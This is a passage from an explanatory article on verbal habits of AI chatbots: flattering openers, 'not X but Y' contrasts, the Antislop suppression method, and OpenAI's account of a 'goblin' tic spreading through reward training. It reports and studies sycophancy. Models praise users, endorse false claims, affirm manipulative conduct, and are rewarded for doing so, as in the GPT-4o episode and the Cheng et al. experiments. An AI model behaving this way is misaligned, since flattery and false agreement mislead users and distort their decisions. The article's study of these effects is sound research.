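Other explanations also fit these events. The A/B test recorded usage patterns as well as single comparisons, though OpenAI doesn't report how long it lasted. The people who complained may not have been the people who clicked thumbs-up. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, and a weekend of angry posts can't show what most of them thought. To test Piper's guess, OpenAI would have to give randomly chosen users a more flattering model for several weeks and see whether their ratings fell.

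### Claude's rules on praise and agreement

Anthropic was trying to suppress flattering openers before the GPT-4o episode. Hackaday's *All system prompts for Anthropic's Claude revealed* (2024) mentions an instruction telling Claude not to start its answers with fawning filler affirmations.

The Claude 4 models, released in May 2025, had a more specific rule against beginning a response by calling a question, idea or observation "good, great, fascinating, profound, excellent, or any other positive adjective". According to O'Reilly's *Unpacking Claude's System Prompt*, the rule was new in the prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.

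Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.1, from August 2025, the same rule, along with separate instructions about agreement. It told the model to evaluate theories and claims critically and point out errors in dubious ones, and to think carefully before accepting a user's correction, "since users sometimes make errors themselves". A model could follow the rule about openers and still break both of these instructions.

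Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, were meanwhile tired of "You're absolutely right!" In July 2025, one user filed a bug report on GitHub complaining that Claude used the phrase in a sizeable share of its responses. In the user's example, Claude asked whether to simplify some code, the user answered "Yes please", and Claude declared the user absolutely right, although the user had made no claim that could be right or wrong. The phrase was a pure tic in that exchange and did no harm beyond irritating the user. It would be more worrying if Claude said it after a user's mistaken correction.

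The published rule might not have prevented the phrase anyway. It prohibits praise for a question, idea or observation, whereas "You're absolutely right!" is about the person. This is a common difficulty with rules about wording, because developers have to anticipate the form a habit will take. The published prompts also cover only Claude's apps, so the rule may not have applied to Claude Code.

Anthropic soon dropped the rule from some of its prompts. The autumn 2025 prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 contain neither the ban on opening with praise nor the general instruction to evaluate claims critically. They keep a narrower instruction not to reinforce beliefs that may be symptoms of mania or psychosis.

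Anthropic may have deleted the instruction against opening with praise because training had already taught the 4.5 models not to do it. O'Reilly describes many prompt instructions as temporary fixes. When Claude 4 replaced Claude 3.7, Anthropic removed the old fixes, including one for counting letters, and the new model could count the letters in "strawberry" without help. But the deletion is weak evidence that the 4.5 models had stopped opening with praise, because the published prompts don't explain it or report how often the models praised users.

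In its tone instructions for Claude Opus 5 (a version dated November 2026), Anthropic asks for a warm tone and a willingness to "push back and be honest". It also tells the model to avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", on the grounds that such words seem disingenuous. The instructions don't mention opening praise.

### GPT-5 becomes warmer

OpenAI faced the opposite complaint in August 2025, when it released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* describes the reaction as the largest user backlash in the company's history. Some users had become attached to GPT-4o. Altman told reporters that only a very small percentage of users had such one-sided relationships, but he conceded that OpenAI had "screwed some things up in the rollout". The company restored access to its earlier models within days.

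Users had also found GPT-5 too formal, and OpenAI decided to change the model's personality. In a post on X quoted in BGR's *AI Personality Changes*, the company promised "small, genuine touches like 'Good question' or 'Great start,' not flattery". It also said that internal tests had shown no rise in sycophancy.

That same month, Anthropic was instructing Opus 4.1 never to call a question good, so it was treating as a defect almost the same words that OpenAI was treating as an improvement. Both decisions are understandable. A tutor who says "Great start" may encourage a nervous student if the start really is promising, but the phrase gives no information about anyone's work when a chatbot says it to everyone.

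Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* objected that OpenAI hadn't explained how praising what users write differs from sycophancy. OpenAI's claim could still be true in the most important sense if its tests measured whether GPT-5 endorsed false claims or bad plans, because the model could praise more questions without endorsing more mistakes. But the announcement didn't describe the tests or give figures, so readers couldn't tell whether the tests measured agreement, praise or both.

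The warmer tone annoyed other users. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* reported a backlash in its headline. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer about to release a product built on GPT-5 complained that "Great question!" was "leaking into responses" that hadn't contained it before. One complaint can't establish how common the phrase had become, but it shows how a personality that pleases people chatting in an app may be unwelcome in a product that another developer builds on the same model.

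### From "Great start" to "cringe"

OpenAI has continued to adjust its models' tone since then. For instance, it checked GPT-5.1 for verbal tics in response to complaints that the model was overfamiliar. The table lists the main changes OpenAI announced between April 2025 and May 2026.

| Date | Model | Announced change |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2025 | GPT-4o | More proactive responses |
| 29 April 2025 | GPT-4o | Update withdrawn because of sycophancy |
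| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Warmer, with touches such as "Good question" |
| 22 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational, with better adaptation of tone to context |
| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured and grounded |
| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer unnecessary proclamations and moralizing preambles |
| 16 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…" |
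| 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | More natural in everyday conversation |

OpenAI released the more conversational and more measured versions of GPT-5.2 less than three weeks apart. A model can be both, but the sequence suggests OpenAI was still searching for a tone most people would accept. Its release notes give no measurements for any of these changes.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) acknowledges that the previous model, GPT-5.2 Instant, could sound "cringe", with an overbearing manner and unwarranted assumptions about what users intended or felt. OpenAI cut back on phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath." Such phrases imply that the user is upset, much as flattering openers like "Great question!" imply that the user wants approval.

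OpenAI attributed the improvements to user feedback and said that problems with tone don't always show up in benchmarks. It had said much the same after the GPT-4o rollback.

Later updates also addressed the content of answers. In August 2026, OpenAI revised the Model Spec to clarify how a model should respond when a user's premise is false or unsupported. This change directly addresses sycophantic agreement, however the answer begins. The October entry for GPT-6 in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* covers visual and interactive answers and doesn't mention warmth or flattery.

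### Does the bias go away with the phrase?

OpenAI's launch page for GPT-5.3 Instant shows two answers to the question "why can't i find love in san francisco". GPT-5.2 began by assuring the user that "you're not broken, and it's not just you". GPT-5.3 left out this sentence and went straight into its answer, which OpenAI presents as an improvement.

GPT-5.3's response still reassures the user. It opens with the claim that many smart, attractive people struggle with dating in San Francisco, usually through no fault of their own. Two later headings read "Ironically, it's harder for high-quality people" and "You might not be the problem". The response ends by attributing the difficulty to some mix of the city's culture, timing, the people the user meets and chance.

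GPT-5.2's answer was more critical in one respect. It suggested that the user might be choosing emotionally unavailable partners, moving in too narrow a social circle or looking in the wrong places. Those suggestions may have been wrong, but they were about things the user could change. The newer answer dropped the stock phrase and, if anything, flattered the user more. OpenAI chose this one example to illustrate style, and it can't show how the two models compare in general, but it does show that a model can drop a phrase and still convey the same message.

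Research on the inside of models points the same way. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), Vennemeyer and colleagues separated three behaviours: sycophantic agreement, in which a model goes along with a user's false claim; genuine agreement, in which the claim is true; and sycophantic praise. They looked for each behaviour in the model's activations, the numbers that it computes while processing text. For a given behaviour, they averaged the activations for examples that showed it and subtracted the average for examples that didn't:

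d = mean(h | behaviour present) − mean(h | behaviour absent)

Here h is a list of activations at one point in the model, and d is a direction associated with the behaviour. The researchers added or subtracted a multiple of d from the activations while the model was answering and observed what changed. They found distinct directions for the three behaviours and could strengthen or weaken each one without much effect on the others. This held across several model families and sizes.

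If a model represents praise and false agreement separately, suppressing one need not suppress the other. This also makes OpenAI's claim about GPT-5 more plausible, since a model could become more complimentary without endorsing more errors. But the experiment changed activations directly, while developers usually change prompts or rewards. A thumbs-up reward could strengthen both praise and agreement because users like both, even if the model represents them separately, and this may have happened with GPT-4o.

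A more direct test would run the same model with and without the rule against opening praise, and count how often it opened with flattery and how often it endorsed a user's false claims. If the rule reduced the flattery but not the endorsements, it would have changed only the tone. Anthropic's published prompts contain the rule but no such comparison.

Tests of agreement can detect flattery that a filter for stock phrases like "Great question!" would miss. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng et al., 2025) presented 11 models with moral conflicts, first from one party's perspective and then from the other's. In 48% of cases, the models told both parties that they weren't in the wrong. At most one of those answers could be right if the two accounts really conflicted.

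### What people make of sycophantic advice

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) studied how sycophancy affects users. It first compared advice from 11 models with advice from people. The models affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the user described manipulating or deceiving someone.

They then ran two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants in all. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. Those who received sycophantic advice became more convinced that they had been in the right and less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing.

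They nevertheless rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted the sycophantic model more, and were more willing to use it again. This is a serious problem for any developer that trains on users' ratings, because the people whose judgement the model had affected would have rated it highly.

These results seem to conflict with the complaints about GPT-4o, which matters for whether annoyance can serve as a warning of harm. Piper's explanation could reconcile them, because the participants had brief interactions, while the annoyed users had met the same enthusiasm in many conversations. Or people may object to conspicuous praise but not recognize agreement as flattery when the subject is their own quarrel. For example, "You're stepping into something very big" looks ridiculous in a screenshot of somebody else's chat, but a person who is told "You did what you could, and she should have called"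 may just find it perceptive.

The experiments can't settle which explanation is right. They measured intentions more than later behaviour, and a short study can't show whether people would tire of a sycophantic adviser after a month. The experiments also dealt with personal conflicts, which may have no agreed answer. A programmer whose assistant keeps approving broken code is more likely to notice, because the program will eventually fail.

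## "Not X but Y" and other sentence patterns

Some habits of language models lie in how they build sentences, whatever words they use. These four invented examples come from an imaginary article about a public library:

- A corrective contrast denies one thing in order to assert another: "A library isn't just a building, it's a promise."
- A group of three lists three qualities where one or two might do: "The new branch is bright, welcoming and inclusive."
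- A trailing participle clause adds a comment to a finished sentence: "The council extended the opening hours, highlighting the need for quiet places to study."
- A dramatic fragment cuts a sentence short for effect: "Then the funding stopped. Overnight."

All four patterns are good English. The University of Calgary (2025) points out that people used such conventions before language models did, and that groups of three are a standard device in marketing.

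Sentence patterns are harder to count than words like "delve" because each pattern has many wordings. A contrast can take the form "not X but Y", "X, not Y", "X rather than Y" or "less X than Y", and a program that searches for one form misses the others. It also finds sentences that make no contrast. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, searched papers on natural language processing (NLP) for the form "X, not Y". They had GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, check 50 matches from 2019 and 50 from 2026. It accepted 94% of the 2026 matches but only 38% of the older ones, which came from messier text. The raw rate rose about fourfold between the two years, or about tenfold after correcting for false matches. False matches are also a problem for bans, since a ban on "It's not" would also block "It's not raining".

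Human readers can recognize a sentence pattern however it is worded, but they are slow. For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), five professional copy-editors took 10 to 15 minutes per article to mark suspect passages in articles averaging 871 words. They disagreed more about terminology and labelling than about which passages to mark. Software can compare sequences of parts of speech, such as adjective, noun, verb. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) cites earlier research in which models repeated these sequences more than people did.

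### Grammar before and after instruction tuning

*Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) compares human writing with text from GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, and the base and instruction-tuned versions of two sizes of Llama 3. The researchers gave each model about 500 words from each of 12,000 English texts, including news, fiction, academic writing and podcast transcripts, and asked for 500 more in the same style. All six models produced usable output for 8,290 of the texts. The researchers compared this output with the next 500 words of the human-written texts by counting 66 features that the linguist Douglas Biber uses to describe differences between genres.

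GPT-4o used present participle clauses 5.3 times as often as the human authors did. This count includes participle clauses anywhere in a sentence, not only trailing ones such as "highlighting the need for". Nominalizations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") were 2.1 times as frequent. Phrases joined by words such as "and" were 1.9 times as frequent, a figure that includes pairs as well as groups of three. Biber's features don't count corrective contrasts or dramatic fragments separately.

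The tuned Llama models also overused participle clauses, while the base models stayed close to human rates, so later training seems to have added most of the overuse. Part of the gap may come from the task, because base models continue a text by design, while the tuned models had to follow an instruction to imitate one. The larger models were no closer to human style than the smaller ones.

A classifier that saw only these 66 features could usually tell people from models, and it mistook 4.2% of the models' texts for human writing. Similar classifiers did much worse on scientific abstracts by GPT-3.5, so the differences vary with the model and genre. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that Biber's features still separated human from model text well in every genre it tested. According to *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026), instruction-tuned models from 2025 used a narrower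 range of grammatical constructions than older models or human news writers.

### Contrasts in research papers

Zamaraeva and colleagues had become annoyed by "rather than" while reviewing papers for NLP conferences. They compared 4,744 papers from 2019 with 1,821 from the first nine months of 2026. The frequency of "rather than" rose from 0.134 to 0.993 per 1,000 words. "Not X but Y" rose only from 0.097 to 0.126, and "instead of" fell from 0.165 to 0.105, so the increase was limited to certain forms.

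They also had models write whole papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. GPT-4o reviewed each draft, and the model that wrote it then revised it. None of the prompts contained a contrast of this kind. The table gives occurrences per 1,000 words in papers based on 2019 titles, with 200 papers for each GPT model and 45 for each Claude model.

| Writer | "Rather than", draft | "Rather than", revised | "X, not Y", draft | "X, not Y", revised |
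|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.62 | 1.98 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 1.98 | 1.84 | 1.23 | 1.77 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 1.08 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.32 |

The 200 real papers contained "rather than" 0.11 times per 1,000 words. GPT-4o, from 2024, used it about as rarely, while GPT-5.6 Sol used it about 15 times as often in its first drafts. Among OpenAI's models, this habit is therefore newer than "delve". The Claude models, writing from 2026 titles, used the phrase about as often as the real authors. That would make sense if many of those authors had help from a similar model, but the experiment can't show that they did.

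*Antislop* found "It's not X, it's Y" up to 6.3 times as often in some models' output as in human writing. Zamaraeva and colleagues cite *AI tells*, an industry study of web articles in which GPT-6 Astra used a broad group of corrective phrases about 12 times as often as people did. These ratios can't be used to rank the models because the studies counted different phrases and used different human text for comparison.

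Broader counts of negation are consistent with this. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports more negations in scientific text that models had modified, and *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) reports that contractions such as "isn't" have become markedly more frequent in recent models' output. But a sentence can contain "isn't" without using the "not X but Y" pattern.

### Corrections that nobody needed

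Peng and colleagues judged each Mandarin correction by its context. "The bottleneck is not the CPU, but disk I/O" is useful to someone who has just said that a faster CPU didn't help. If nobody has mentioned the CPU, the sentence may still be true, but it corrects a belief nobody expressed.

Researchers examined 307 uses of "not X, but Y" by five commercial models. Of these, 45.9% were useful, 52.8% were correct but unneeded, and four were wrong or misleading. Among 33 uses by people, 63.6% were useful and 33.3% were unneeded. Claude Sonnet 5.5 labeled the models' uses, and the labels were then audited. The human sample is small, with only 11 unneeded uses.

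The models used the pattern 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as people. If about 46% of each model's uses were useful, the models also made roughly two to seven times as many useful corrections as people. The people answered different questions from the models, which may explain some of the excess.

Readers' reactions to "rather than" vary more than these categories suggest. In the study by Zamaraeva and colleagues, two of the researchers read 1,000 uses without knowing which papers they came from. The first found 11.5% of the uses from randomly sampled 2026 papers annoying, compared with 1.6% for 2019, and the second found 8.3% annoying, compared with none for 2019. Across the whole sample, 91 uses annoyed the first reader and 66 annoyed the second, but only 19 annoyed both. Both expected the newer papers to annoy them more, which may have made them more alert to the phrase in general.

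Even a low rate adds up over a paper. If each use has a probability p of annoying a reader, the chance that at least one of k uses will do so is:

P(at least one annoying use) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The median 2026 paper had six uses. If the uses are independent, and each has the 11.5% chance of annoying the first reader, such a paper has a 52% chance of containing at least one annoying use.

### Why training might favour contrasts

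Human raters seem to like "rather than", at least in single answers. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that, in two sets of human preference data, answers containing the phrase had 1.24 and 1.37 times the odds of winning, after adjusting for length. In two sets judged by other models, the factors were 0.99 and 1.09. If the factor of 1.24 reflected a real preference for the phrase, ideal preference training with a penalty weight β of 0.1 would multiply the odds of an answer containing it by 1.24^10, about 8.6. But answers with the phrase may also have been better in other ways.

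To isolate the clause's effect, the researchers gave reward models pairs of nearly identical sentences. One sentence kept its original "rather than" clause, and the other replaced it with a clause of the same length that drew no contrast. All four reward models scored the original higher on average. The two clauses also differed in content, so this doesn't prove that the models rewarded the contrast itself.

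Peng and colleagues found that three of five reward models scored "not X, but Y" higher than "Y, not X", even when the correction was unneeded. Two language models acting as judges also slightly preferred answers with the correction to ones that stated only Y, and this preference was about as strong whether or not the context called for the correction.

Evidence from the training stages is mixed. Peng and colleagues found that preference training, like the earlier training on example answers, tended to make the Mandarin pattern more frequent in the open models they studied. Zamaraeva and colleagues found no such rise for "rather than" in Tülu 3 8B, an open English-language model with published training stages. But few of the short papers the model wrote contained the phrase at any stage, so even a doubling would have been hard to detect.

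Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that models learn to reject a stronger claim because doing so looks careful. Some evidence comes from a public collection in which each model received a randomly chosen principle in its system prompt. Compared with an instruction to be helpful, an instruction to be honest raised the odds of "not X but Y" by 34% and of "rather than" by 15%, and cut the odds of "not only X but Y" by 32%. Because the principles were chosen at random, the instruction probably caused these changes. But the models date from 2023, and prompting a model to be honest may not have the same effect as training it to be honest.

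### How Antislop removes a pattern

*Antislop* describes how to suppress overused phrases while a model writes and how to train the model to avoid them. The process begins with 2,000 pieces of creative writing from the model. Software divides how often each word or short phrase appears in them by how often it appears in human text, including Reddit stories and Project Gutenberg books. The name "Elara" appeared 85,513 times as often in stories by Google's Gemma 3 12B as in the human text.

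The phrases with the highest ratios go on a ban list. The software can also ban sentence patterns, using search expressions that cover several wordings. A model chooses each token according to a set of probabilities. A program called the Antislop sampler intervenes as follows:

1. It checks the new text for anything on the ban list.
2. When it finds a match, it returns to the token where the banned text began.
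3. It multiplies that token's probability by 10^(−10s), where s is the strength of the ban, from 0 to 1.
4. It chooses again among the tokens that are still reasonably likely compared with the best one.

Suppose a user asks for an essay about tapestries, and "Tapestry" has a probability of 0.99 but is on the ban list. At a strength of 0.2, its probability falls to 0.0099. The next most likely token, "Mural", has a probability of only 0.0005, about 5% of the reduced figure. This is below the 10% cutoff in this example, so the sampler keeps "Tapestry". A weak ban still allows a word when there is no good alternative.

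With a strict ban on "not X but Y" and its close relatives, the sampler reduced the pattern to zero in Qwen3 4B, a small open model. But frequent backtracking cut the rate of text generation by 69% with 1,000 banned items and by 96% with 8,000.

Fine-tuning avoids this cost by changing the model's weights. Each backtrack supplies a training example with the text so far, the rejected token r and several plausible alternatives. For each alternative c, the main part of the training loss, which training tries to reduce, is:

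loss = w · ln(1 + exp(m − (y_c − y_r)))

Here y is the score the model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities, and m is the lead the alternative should have over the rejected token. The weight w shrinks to zero as the alternative reaches that lead, so training stops widening the gap. Other terms keep the model's remaining scores close to their original values. *Antislop* calls this method final token preference optimization (FTPO).

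The table compares FTPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO) on Gemma 3 12B. Suppression is the reduction in banned phrases. The last two columns give scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Version | Suppression | Writing quality | Long stories | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 59.0% | 88.8% |
| FTPO, 2,000 bans | 92.4% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 55.9% | 87.6% |
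| FTPO, 8,000 bans | 83.4% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 59.2% | 88.9% |
| DPO, 2,000 bans | 82.0% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 54.1% | 84.7% |
| DPO, 8,000 bans | 81.4% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 57.1% | 86.4% |

FTPO removed more of the banned phrases than DPO in the 2,000-ban test and slightly more in the 8,000-ban test, and it damaged the writing much less. However, the version with 2,000 bans lost about three points on MMLU. FTPO was also less effective on Llama 3.3 70B, where it removed only 66% of the banned phrases. The researchers trained only that model's final layer because the model degraded easily.

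GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored the writing in *Antislop*, which leaves a comparison with human ratings to future work. The lack of human ratings matters especially for contrasts, because the model judges in Peng and colleagues' study tended to prefer answers that kept them.

The test on "not X but Y" used only the sampler. Fine-tuning might work less well on sentence patterns, because the first token of "It's not a phone, it's a companion" is "It", and training against "It" in enough contexts could also suppress harmless sentences.

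### Does the pattern come back in another form?

A count of zero for "not X but Y" in Qwen's output doesn't rule out that the model began writing "X rather than Y" instead. *Antislop* cites research in which models evaded other bans with small changes in spelling or closely related word forms. It also warns that telling a model to avoid certain words may make it use them more. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) reports that prompts only marginally reduced some differences from human style.

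In its revisions, GPT-6 Sol seems to have replaced one contrastive phrase with another. In the papers based on 2019 titles, "rather than" fell from 1.98 to 1.84 occurrences per 1,000 words, while "X, not Y" rose from 1.23 to 1.77. The same happened in papers based on 2026 titles. Zamaraeva and colleagues argue that if one phrase were suppressed, another form would probably take over its function.

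Their sentence-by-sentence comparison gives only limited support to this idea. It covers the three Claude models, which removed "rather than" from 158 sentences while revising. Another contrast replaced it in only 29 of these. Where "X, not Y" became more common, it appeared mostly in new sentences. Nobody had told the models to avoid "rather than", so the experiment doesn't test the effect of a ban. To test that, researchers would need to ban one form and then count all forms of contrast, including those in new sentences.

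OpenAI promised to cut phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath." from GPT-5.3 Instant. These are dramatic fragments, but OpenAI objected only to their overbearing tone, so a model could follow that guidance and still write "Then the funding stopped. Overnight."

### Wikipedia's record of the signs

Volunteer editors use Wikipedia's field guide *Signs of AI writing* to find undisclosed machine-written text. They keep revising it, so copies and reports from different dates show which patterns they were noticing at the time.

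Fast Company's *How to disguise your AI writing* (August 2025) described the entries in Wikipedia's guide on groups of three and on "negative parallelisms", such as calling a restaurant not only good for Italian food but also a model of local enterprise. Dataconomy's *Wikipedia releases guide to spot AI written articles* (September 2025) also mentioned both, along with superficial analysis in phrases ending in "-ing". Hicks (2025), in *LLM writing is shallow and superficial*, copied the guide's section on language and tone on 7 September and suggested that students use it to deepen their own writing.

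Zamaraeva and colleagues consulted the guide on 2 October 2026 and cite it as evidence that readers outside research associate contrasts, including "rather than", with language models. Contrasts have therefore remained on the editors' list for more than a year. This doesn't show that the newest models use contrasts as much as older ones did, because editors also encounter text from older models and have no reason to delete a sign that still helps them find it.

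## Goblins and gremlins in OpenAI's GPT-5 models

In early 2026, some ChatGPT users began to notice the word "goblin" in answers that had nothing to do with folklore. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) quotes an answer that ended "because ovens are filthy little goblins". In the Hacker News post *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, the user pants2 counted three mentions of goblins in four messages, including a warning that something "turns into legal goblins fast". ChatGPT used the word as a metaphor for small, troublesome things, so it could appear in answers on almost any subject.

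OpenAI published an explanation on 29 April 2026. Developers rarely describe the cause of a tic in this much detail. Altman's account of the em dashes, for example, was a casual remark in an interview.

### From a routine check to a public explanation

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both words to be included. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%.

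The company didn't find this especially alarming at the time. A 175% increase makes a word 2.75 times as frequent, but the word may still be very rare. If one answer in 100,000 had mentioned a goblin before, fewer than three in 100,000 would have done so afterwards. OpenAI's account gives the increase but not the rates, so readers can't tell how often users saw the word.

The habit grew with GPT-5.4, which came out in March 2026, and users and staff noticed. Employees still saw it when they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that Jakub Pachocki, who leads OpenAI's research, asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn in text characters and got something closer to a goblin.

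OpenAI investigated again because people kept noticing the creatures and because the habit had become specific enough to reproduce. It also says that the growing number of employee reports had become "concerning". No drop in an evaluation score had revealed the problem.

On 28 April, Willison (2026) quoted a line from Codex's instructions that told GPT-5.5 never to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". OpenAI published its explanation of the habit the next day. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* suggests that the company did so because so many people were talking about the creatures. OpenAI had already begun to correct the habit by then.

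### Tracing the goblins to a personality

ChatGPT let users choose a personality, which gave the model extra instructions about tone. The "Nerdy" personality told it to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and to undercut pretension with playful language. OpenAI found that Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions. To compare the two groups, divide each one's share of mentions by its share of responses:

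(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses. Responses to users who hadn't chosen Nerdy still contained a third of all the mentions, because there were 39 times as many of these responses.

OpenAI argues that the word would have spread more evenly if a broad internet trend were the cause. The blogger andreea, in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, calls this argument reasonable but not enough, since internet culture can supply the vocabulary that training then amplifies. Engineers have long blamed gremlins for mysterious faults, and one person replying to pants2 suggests that models tend to use such metaphors because a single word conveys a lot of meaning. That could explain why the metaphor was available to the model, but not why its use jumped from one version to the next.

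The factor of 78 doesn't measure the effect of training, either. People who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk more about fantasy games, and a prompt that asks for playful language might produce some mentions of goblins without any special reward.

OpenAI next avoided the first of these problems by comparing answers to the same task. It used Codex to compare answers that the model had generated during reinforcement learning, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some with neither word. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to the answers with creature words.

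A reward unaffected by the creature words would score them higher in about half the datasets. OpenAI reports neither the number of datasets nor the size of the difference in reward. If there were 21 datasets, 76.2% would be 16 of them, and such a reward would produce a share at least that high about 1% of the time. With hundreds of datasets, chance would be an even less likely explanation.

The audit also can't show whether the word itself or the style around it raised the score. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably playful in other ways, and OpenAI had designed the reward to favour playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer noun and scoring the answer again would isolate the word's effect. Zhang and colleagues tested lists and bold text in a similar way, but OpenAI describes no such test. The word could have spread even if it didn't raise scores, because training reinforces everything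 in a high-scoring answer.

It is unclear whether people preferred the responses that mentioned goblins. Mother Jones describes the rewards as rankings by human evaluators, but OpenAI mentions only a reward signal and doesn't specify whether people or a model judged the responses.

### How the habit spread to other prompts

The Nerdy reward applied only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt. To find out why goblins also appeared in other answers, OpenAI tracked how often the model mentioned them during training, with and without that prompt. As mentions increased under the Nerdy prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it, so OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred to answers written without the prompt.

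A reward that applies only under the Nerdy prompt can still change a model's answers to other prompts, because the model uses the same weights for all of them. The ideal policy in the formula for preference training wouldn't change this way, because the formula treats each prompt separately.

A language model scores each possible next word, then converts the scores into probabilities. If training added 1.1 to the score for "goblin" under every prompt, the odds of the word would roughly triple, because exp(1.1) is about 3. Nerdy responses might go from 78 goblins per 100,000 to 234, and other responses from 1 to 3. The proportional increase would be the same, but only users of the Nerdy personality would be likely to notice it. This is a simplification, and OpenAI hasn't shown that the weights changed in this way.

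The parallel increase is good evidence of transfer, but another reward or a new batch of examples could also have raised both rates. A stronger test, which OpenAI has not published, would be to train the same model with and without the Nerdy reward and compare how often each version mentions goblins under ordinary prompts.

### A loop through the training data

Reusing a model's own answers as training examples could have spread the habit further. If a model in Nerdy training compared a messy spreadsheet to a goblin's pantry, and a developer reused that answer as an example without the Nerdy prompt, the model would learn to write this way for everyone. OpenAI doesn't say whether its reused answers kept their original prompts.

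The formula shows how quickly such a loop could amplify a small preference. If each round reaches the ideal policy and the next round starts from there, then after n rounds:

πₙ(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(n · r(x, y) / β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The penalty β limits drift within each round, but it is measured from the model at the start of that round, which earlier rounds have already changed. Three rounds therefore have the same effect as one round with a third of the penalty. If an answer with a goblin has a reward advantage of 0.05 and β is 0.1, one round multiplies its odds by 1.6, three rounds by 4.5 and five by about 12.

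These numbers are invented, and a real loop would be weaker if most of the new examples came from elsewhere.

OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's example answers and found many that contained "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. It didn't report what share of the examples contained these words or how many of those examples earlier models had written.

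GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, although OpenAI never launched it with the Nerdy personality, so the habit no longer depended on users choosing that personality. The reused answers may be responsible, but OpenAI had begun training GPT-5.5 before finding the cause, so the Nerdy reward may also have influenced the new model directly.

### Goblin experiments on small models

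Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's analysis without its reward and its users' conversations, but they can train a goblin habit into other models. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) did so in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, using two small open models, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. They told a model to mention a goblin in every answer to thousands of ordinary questions. Asked for the time in Perth, it cited the ancient wisdom of the goblins. They then trained other models to imitate these answers under various system prompts and tested whether the habit appeared under different prompts.

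How much the goblin habit spread to other prompts depended heavily on the training prompt. When Zhao and colleagues trained with the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the share of answers mentioning goblins was 61.9 percentage points higher under that prompt than under the others. When they trained Qwen with "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under the others, even though one of the others was almost identical to OpenAI's ban on creatures.

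Zhao and colleagues explain this with a default persona, the helpful assistant that a model plays when it has no special instructions. They propose that this persona influences the model's behaviour under every prompt, so the effects of training that changes it would spread widely, while training under a more distinctive character would mostly affect that character. The four learned behaviours they tested, including sycophancy, did tend to stay more confined when the model's internal activations under the training prompt were further from the default. The average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

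These results may not count against OpenAI's explanation, even though training under a nerdy prompt produced little spread, because the two studies measured spread differently. An increase from 0.01% to 0.4% under ordinary prompts would be a fortyfold rise by OpenAI's relative measure but negligible in percentage points.

A model's earlier training also mattered. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues first taught a model the goblin habit with no system prompt, then taught it the habit again under one of three other prompts. The table shows goblin rates averaged across those three prompts.

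| Training | Under the second-stage prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Second stage only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Both stages | 72.8% | 68.0% |

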